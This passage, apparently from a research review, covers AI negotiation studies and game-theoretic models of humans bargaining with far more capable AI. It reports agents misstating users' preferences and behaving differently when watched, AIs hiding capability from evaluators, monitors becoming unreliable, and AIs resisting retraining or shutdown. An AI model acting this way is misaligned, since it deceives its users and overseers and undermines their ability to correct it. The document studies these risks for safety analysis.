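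No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but broke it 61.9% of the time in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice to save the whole group from a loss.

### With people at the table

An agent may bargain differently when its user joins the conversation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents made more aggressive opening offers and conceded in smaller steps when the user was present. They also presented a flexible preference as fixed in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% when the user was absent. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". A user who tests an agent by sitting in on a few negotiations may therefore misjudge how it bargains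 alone.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students finishing a business-school course on negotiation. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. In a job negotiation with several terms, it took 46.2%, which was not significantly different from an even split. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, so their better result may reflect their preparation as well as the task. GPT-5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

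People may earn less just because an AI represents them, even if it bargains well. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI to the others. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from worse terms in their deals, and the rest from being left out of deals more often.

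Some participants read that the AI players were acting for a human. The gap was almost the same for them, at £0.148 per round compared with £0.160 when the AI players seemed to be acting for themselves.

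## Humans bargaining with far more capable AI

The agents in Project Deal haggled on behalf of people, and the better ones won their users only a few dollars more per item. An AI with goals of its own would bargain for itself, and it could be far more capable than the humans on the other side. The humans' share would depend partly on how much the AI needed them and partly on what would happen if the two sides failed to agree.

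### What bargaining guarantees

In 1950, John Nash proposed a way to predict how two sides will divide the gains from an agreement. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points.

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree. If both would otherwise get nothing, the Nash bargaining solution gives them $50 each. If one would get $40 without a deal and the other nothing, her share is the x that maximizes (x − 40)(100 − x), which is $70. This is her $40 plus half of the remaining $60. A later version allows for unequal bargaining power, so a much stronger bargainer might take $54 of that $60.

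The disagreement point can leave the weaker player worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose a farmer makes $30 a day until a powerful neighbour moves in. Together they could make $100 a day. If they fail to agree, he diverts her water and makes $80, while she makes $10. Nash's solution splits the $10 they gain by agreeing equally, so she gets $15 and he gets $85. Both prefer this to disagreement and nobody has fought, but she makes half of what she made before he came.

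### Dividing resources with an AI

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni asks when a peaceful bargain with AI would leave humans better off than they were before AI. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Five quantities describe their positions:

- Capability (κ) is how much the AI achieves towards its own goal with one unit of resources.
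- Independence (θ) is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if humans get too little to go on working and running infrastructure. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it does not need them.
- Care (α) is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1. Its own goal gets the rest.
- The human cost of conflict (δ) is the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails.
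- The AI's cost of conflict (γ) is what the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

A share x of the resources gives humans a welfare of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are for humans. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If AI makes resources four times as productive for humans, a quarter of the resources gives them the same welfare.

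An AI that does not care about humans will leave them resources only to keep itself productive. If it leaves them a share x, it produces κ(1 − x), and if it takes everything, it produces κθ, where θ is its independence. Leaving them x is better for the AI only if x is below 1 − θ, so it can profitably leave them more than a quarter only if θ is below 0.75. This assumes that a quarter is enough to keep humans productive. If they need more, the larger share replaces the quarter.

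Capability cancels out of this comparison, so an AI a thousand times as capable but just as dependent on humans would face the same limit. But Mohseni expects AI to depend on humans less as it becomes more capable, because it will learn to do all human work and robots will take over the supply chain for computing.

Even when a good deal for humans exists, they may not get it. Suppose the AI's independence is 0.6, so it gains from any deal that leaves humans a share below 0.4, as long as they get the 5% they need to keep working. If humans would lose nothing by failing to agree, and both sides have equal bargaining power, the model's formulas give humans a share of about 0.32. If humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare, their share falls to 0.23, which leaves them slightly worse off than before AI. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, they get just under 0.10.

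Humans could also gain leverage by threatening the AI with losses. A fully independent AI that does not care about humans will leave them more than a quarter only if conflict would destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. Suppose humans could destroy 5 units of output. That is half of the AI's output at capability 10, which is enough to protect them, but only 5% at capability 100, which is too little. Mohseni does not count a relationship that rests on threats alone as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

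### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, only care can keep them as well off as before. Leaving them a quarter of the resources reduces the AI's own output by κ/4 and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.632. The AI prefers this to taking everything only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κ/4, which means that α must exceed

(κ/4) / (κ/4 + 0.632).

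This is 2.5/3.132, or about 0.80, at capability 10 and 25/25.632, or about 0.975, at capability 100. A more generous share would not lower the requirement, because each additional unit benefits humans less than the one before.

These figures are minimums under any way of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it chooses the split it prefers. It gives humans resources until it values keeping the next unit more than the human welfare that unit would add. When humans have a quarter of the resources, an extra unit adds to their welfare at a rate of 4/e, or about 1.47, so α must exceed κ/(κ + 1.47).

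| Capability | Minimum weight on human welfare | Weight if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The weights look more extreme than they are because they depend on the units used for human welfare and AI output. At a weight of 0.975, the AI values a unit of human welfare about as much as 40 units of its own output, compared with 4 units at a weight of 0.80. The AI has to value humans ten times as much because leaving them the same land now reduces its output by ten times as much.

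That depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning it always has better uses for more resources as it becomes more capable. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings in which the value of the AI's goal did not grow with capability, and none of them required a weight of 0.9 or more.

One caring AI may not be enough either. If variants that keep more resources spread faster, an AI that leaves humans a quarter of its resources will spread more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless monitors take at least a quarter of the uncaring variant's resources on average. Monitors that catch half of the uncaring variants would have to take at least half of the resources of those they catch to reach that average. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as uncaring variants spread among them.

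### Why a capable AI might hide it

Humans who see their position weakening might halt the development of more capable AI while they still can, even when continuing would benefit both sides. This is because an AI cannot credibly promise to leave humans a share when it will later have no reason to do so. In one of Mohseni's examples, such wasteful halts occur in 65% of the possible futures if the AI has no care for humans and in 86% if its care is 0.8. The halts are more common with moderate care because it improves the present deal for humans, so they have more to lose by continuing development. They disappear only when care reaches about 0.995.

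Humans need to know how capable the AI is before they can tell when to halt. Mohseni models an evaluation in which a highly capable AI can show its capability or hide it at some loss to itself. The evaluators catch some of the AIs that hide their capability, and humans then decide whether to halt or continue.

Suppose letting an AI continue is worth 1 to humans if it is weak, 2 if it is capable and aligned, and −6 if it is capable and misaligned. If half of capable AIs are misaligned, letting a capable AI continue is worth −2 on average, so humans halt any AI they know to be capable. Suppose continuing is worth 1 to the AI, hiding its capability lowers its payoff by 0.2, and evaluators catch 30% of the AIs that hide. A capable AI then gets 0 if it shows its capability and 0.7 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.5 if it hides it.

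An aligned AI gains at least as much from hiding as a misaligned one, since it also values the good it could do if humans let it continue. Both therefore hide, so catching an AI hiding gives humans no evidence about whether it is aligned. If 20% of AIs are highly capable, humans' average payoff is 0.52, compared with 0.80 if every AI were honest.

The result requires that capability and alignment be independent, and that humans be ready to halt any AI they know to be highly capable. Hiding must reduce the AI's payoff by less than the value of continuing multiplied by its chance of escaping detection. Capable AIs must also be rare enough (below about 42% in this example) that humans still continue with an AI that looks weak. The proof covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

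Mohseni's conclusion that evaluation then fails to reveal capability is too strong. In the example, evaluators still catch 30% of the capable AIs, and the share of capable AIs among those that look weak falls from 20% to 15%. The proof shows only that evaluation does not separate aligned AIs from misaligned ones.

The model also gives both kinds of AI the same penalty for hiding their capability. An AI that strongly disliked deceiving people would show its capability and accept the halt, so the result applies to AIs that care about human welfare but not enough about honesty. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone. If humans could check alignment separately, an aligned AI would have no reason to hide. That check would have to work on an AI that may recognise tests, as the coding assistant did.

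### Would humans still be worth paying?

Many economists would object that humans can be useful to AI without being better than it at anything. Smith (2024) makes this argument from comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 by running an AI engineer, using it for medicine would give up $1,000. It therefore makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI doctor produces five times as much value.

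More computing power would not change this, in Smith's view, because a richer society would also find more valuable things to do with it. For his argument to hold, the limit on AI must be one that humans do not share. People do not need computer chips to think, but they do need energy and land. If AI's owners could turn these into more AI, they might bid up the price until people could not afford food. Horses were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but their stables took up valuable city land. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres use.

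Mohseni agrees that comparative advantage makes humans useful, but argues that they must add more than the resources supporting them could produce if used elsewhere. Suppose the land and energy that support the human doctor for an hour could instead run a fifth as much computing power as the AI engineer uses. That computing power would produce $400, twice what she adds. Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ. And if many people can supply the same work, they will undercut each other until each gets only the disagreement point. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as chip production, could do well while everyone else did badly.

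*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2025) is more hopeful about an AI that is stronger than every government and cares nothing for humans. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has a reason to take less from them. If they cannot leave, a patient AI still prefers taxing them to robbing them. Suppose robbing them yields 100 this year and 10 in each later year, because people stop producing what they cannot keep, while taxing them yields 40 every year. Taxing is then better for the AI if it values each year's income more than two thirds as much as income from the year before.

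Even an AI that will take everything it sees, and has only one chance to do so, may have to pay people in advance, because they could otherwise choose to produce only what they need to live on. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that is short-sighted and that humans can neither punish nor escape. Designing AIs to be short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could therefore backfire.

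All this assumes that the AI needs people to produce what it wants. If it could make 50 a year from the same land without them, it would take the land no matter how patient it was, because 50 is more than the 40 it gets in tax. Thompson also sets a lower standard than Mohseni, since taxed humans may avoid catastrophe and still be much worse off than before AI.

### An AI with enough, or with other interests

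Growth could reduce the share of resources that humans need. If people could use resources 40 times as productively, they would need only a fortieth of them to be as well off as before. An AI of capability 100 would then leave them enough if it put a weight of only 0.80 on human welfare, the same weight required of an AI of capability 10 when humans need a quarter. So the required weight stops rising if human productivity grows as fast as AI capability. Mohseni agrees, but doubts that technology can keep reducing the land, food and energy a person needs. A fully independent AI that puts no weight on human welfare would also have no reason to leave people even a fortieth of resources.

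An AI might also find what it wants somewhere humans have no use for, and leave them alone. Humans would then keep what they had before AI. Mohseni also accepts that the partnership would then end without harm. An AI would harm humans only if it wanted what they have, and it could do so without violence by outbidding them for land and energy.

People may also want to be able to correct an AI, which being left alone does not let them do. Suppose humans care equally about control and consumption, and an AI with all the bargaining power has a goal that it can fully achieve. If humans with full control would correct the AI half the time, it must place a weight of at least 0.5 on their welfare to accept giving them that control. If they would always correct it, the weight must be at least 0.67. The required weight does not grow with the AI's capability, but it does rise as correction becomes more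 effective.

### Giving AIs the right to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law to give humans and AIs more reason to keep the peace. At present an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can delete or retrain it if its goals are wrong. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and humans who foresee the resistance have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma.

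| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI both attack, because attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. A peace treaty would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Giving the AI a right not to be shut down would not reliably help either, because it only moves value from humans to the AI. Humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, and the AI must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking. A one-sided attack must therefore bring in more than 4,000 to satisfy both, so 5,000 is enough but 3,999 is not.

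Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, more than a successful attack. The law could also punish AIs for fraud or violence, because they would have property to lose.

The model leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein say would only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth only 99.9% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth just 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, which is not enough. Each trade has to be worth at least 99.94% as much as the one before. This is not very demanding for parties that trade every day, since it means a trade a year from now must be worth about 80% as much as one today.

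A more serious problem is that even with contracts, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peaceful trade. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so peaceful trade requires each side to trust that the other will not strike first.

Mohseni objects that the AI gains less from each trade as it comes to need humans less. If a trade is worth 0.3 to the AI instead of 3, it takes 16,667 trades to match an attack, and if a trade is worth nothing, no number is enough. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which could not be sure of winning a conflict, though they think comparative advantage could keep humans useful even to AIs far more capable than humans. If an AI had nothing to gain from humans, a law could bind it only if the enforcer were at least as strong as the AI. The enforcer would probably be another AI, so it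 would matter whether that AI cared about humans.

### An economy in which the strong stop buying

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds that humans might buy nothing from a superior AI, even though everything it sells is better. In the paper's model, each agent spends fixed fractions of its money on itself and on every other agent, and the total amount of money never changes. An agent's payoff is the money it holds in the long run, multiplied by what it gets for each dollar it spends.

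Suppose agent B spends all its money on agent A's goods. If A also spends everything on B's goods, each holds half the money on average. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money. So A gains by buying from B only if B's goods give it at least twice as much value per dollar as its own.

In one example with three agents, one seller offers the first agent 9.8 units of value per dollar, while the other offers only 1. The first agent still does slightly better by buying from the worse seller, which spends half of its money on the first agent's goods. The first agent ends up with about 27% of the money, compared with less than 3% if it buys from the better seller.

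Suppose there are two powerful AIs and two humans, and every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs never buy from the humans, because they get better value from each other or themselves. If the humans bought from the AIs, their money would never return. The two groups therefore do not trade in any equilibrium, and the AIs contribute nothing to human welfare.

Cai and colleagues get this result by fixing the value per dollar so that a dollar always buys more from an AI than from a person. In an ordinary market, people running out of money would instead cut their prices until the AIs found something worth buying from them, which is how comparative advantage works. Cai and colleagues also count only the long run, so a person who spent her savings on a cure designed by an AI would appear to have gained nothing.

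### A stronger move that has a counter

Having a more powerful option than an opponent may also be worth less than it seems. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026) gives one player a fourth move, dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. Dynamite does as well as paper against rock and scissors and better against paper, so its holder stops playing paper. The table shows the holder's payoffs.

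| | Opponent: scissors | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dynamite | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the opponent plays scissors 4/9 of the time to guard against dynamite, paper 3/9 and rock 2/9. The holder plays rock 4/9 of the time, dynamite 3/9 and scissors 2/9. Its average payoff is only 1/9 per game, equivalent to a 55.6% chance of winning, up from 50%, if a draw counts as half a win. The holder plays dynamite no more often than it used to play paper, but gains because the threat of dynamite pushes the opponent towards scissors, which makes rock more useful.

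Dynamite would be worth three times as much if the opponent did not know about it. An opponent who kept playing all three moves equally often would lose to dynamite two thirds of the time, giving the holder an average payoff of 1/3 until the opponent noticed.

In larger games, an extra move is usually worth even less. Lohn describes a game with seven moves per player, in which one player's dynamite beats three of the opponent's moves, draws with three and loses to one. This dynamite is worth only 1/35 per game. If the opponent then gets a dynamite that beats just two moves, the player with the stronger dynamite may lose by an average of 1/56 per game. This happens when those two moves are the only one that protected the stronger dynamite from its counter and one that threatened the weaker dynamite.

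These advantages are small only because scissors beat dynamite. If dynamite beat scissors too, its holder would win every game. In Mohseni's model, scissors correspond to whatever humans can still withhold from the AI or do to it. If neither affects the AI any longer, it is like a player whose dynamite beats everything.
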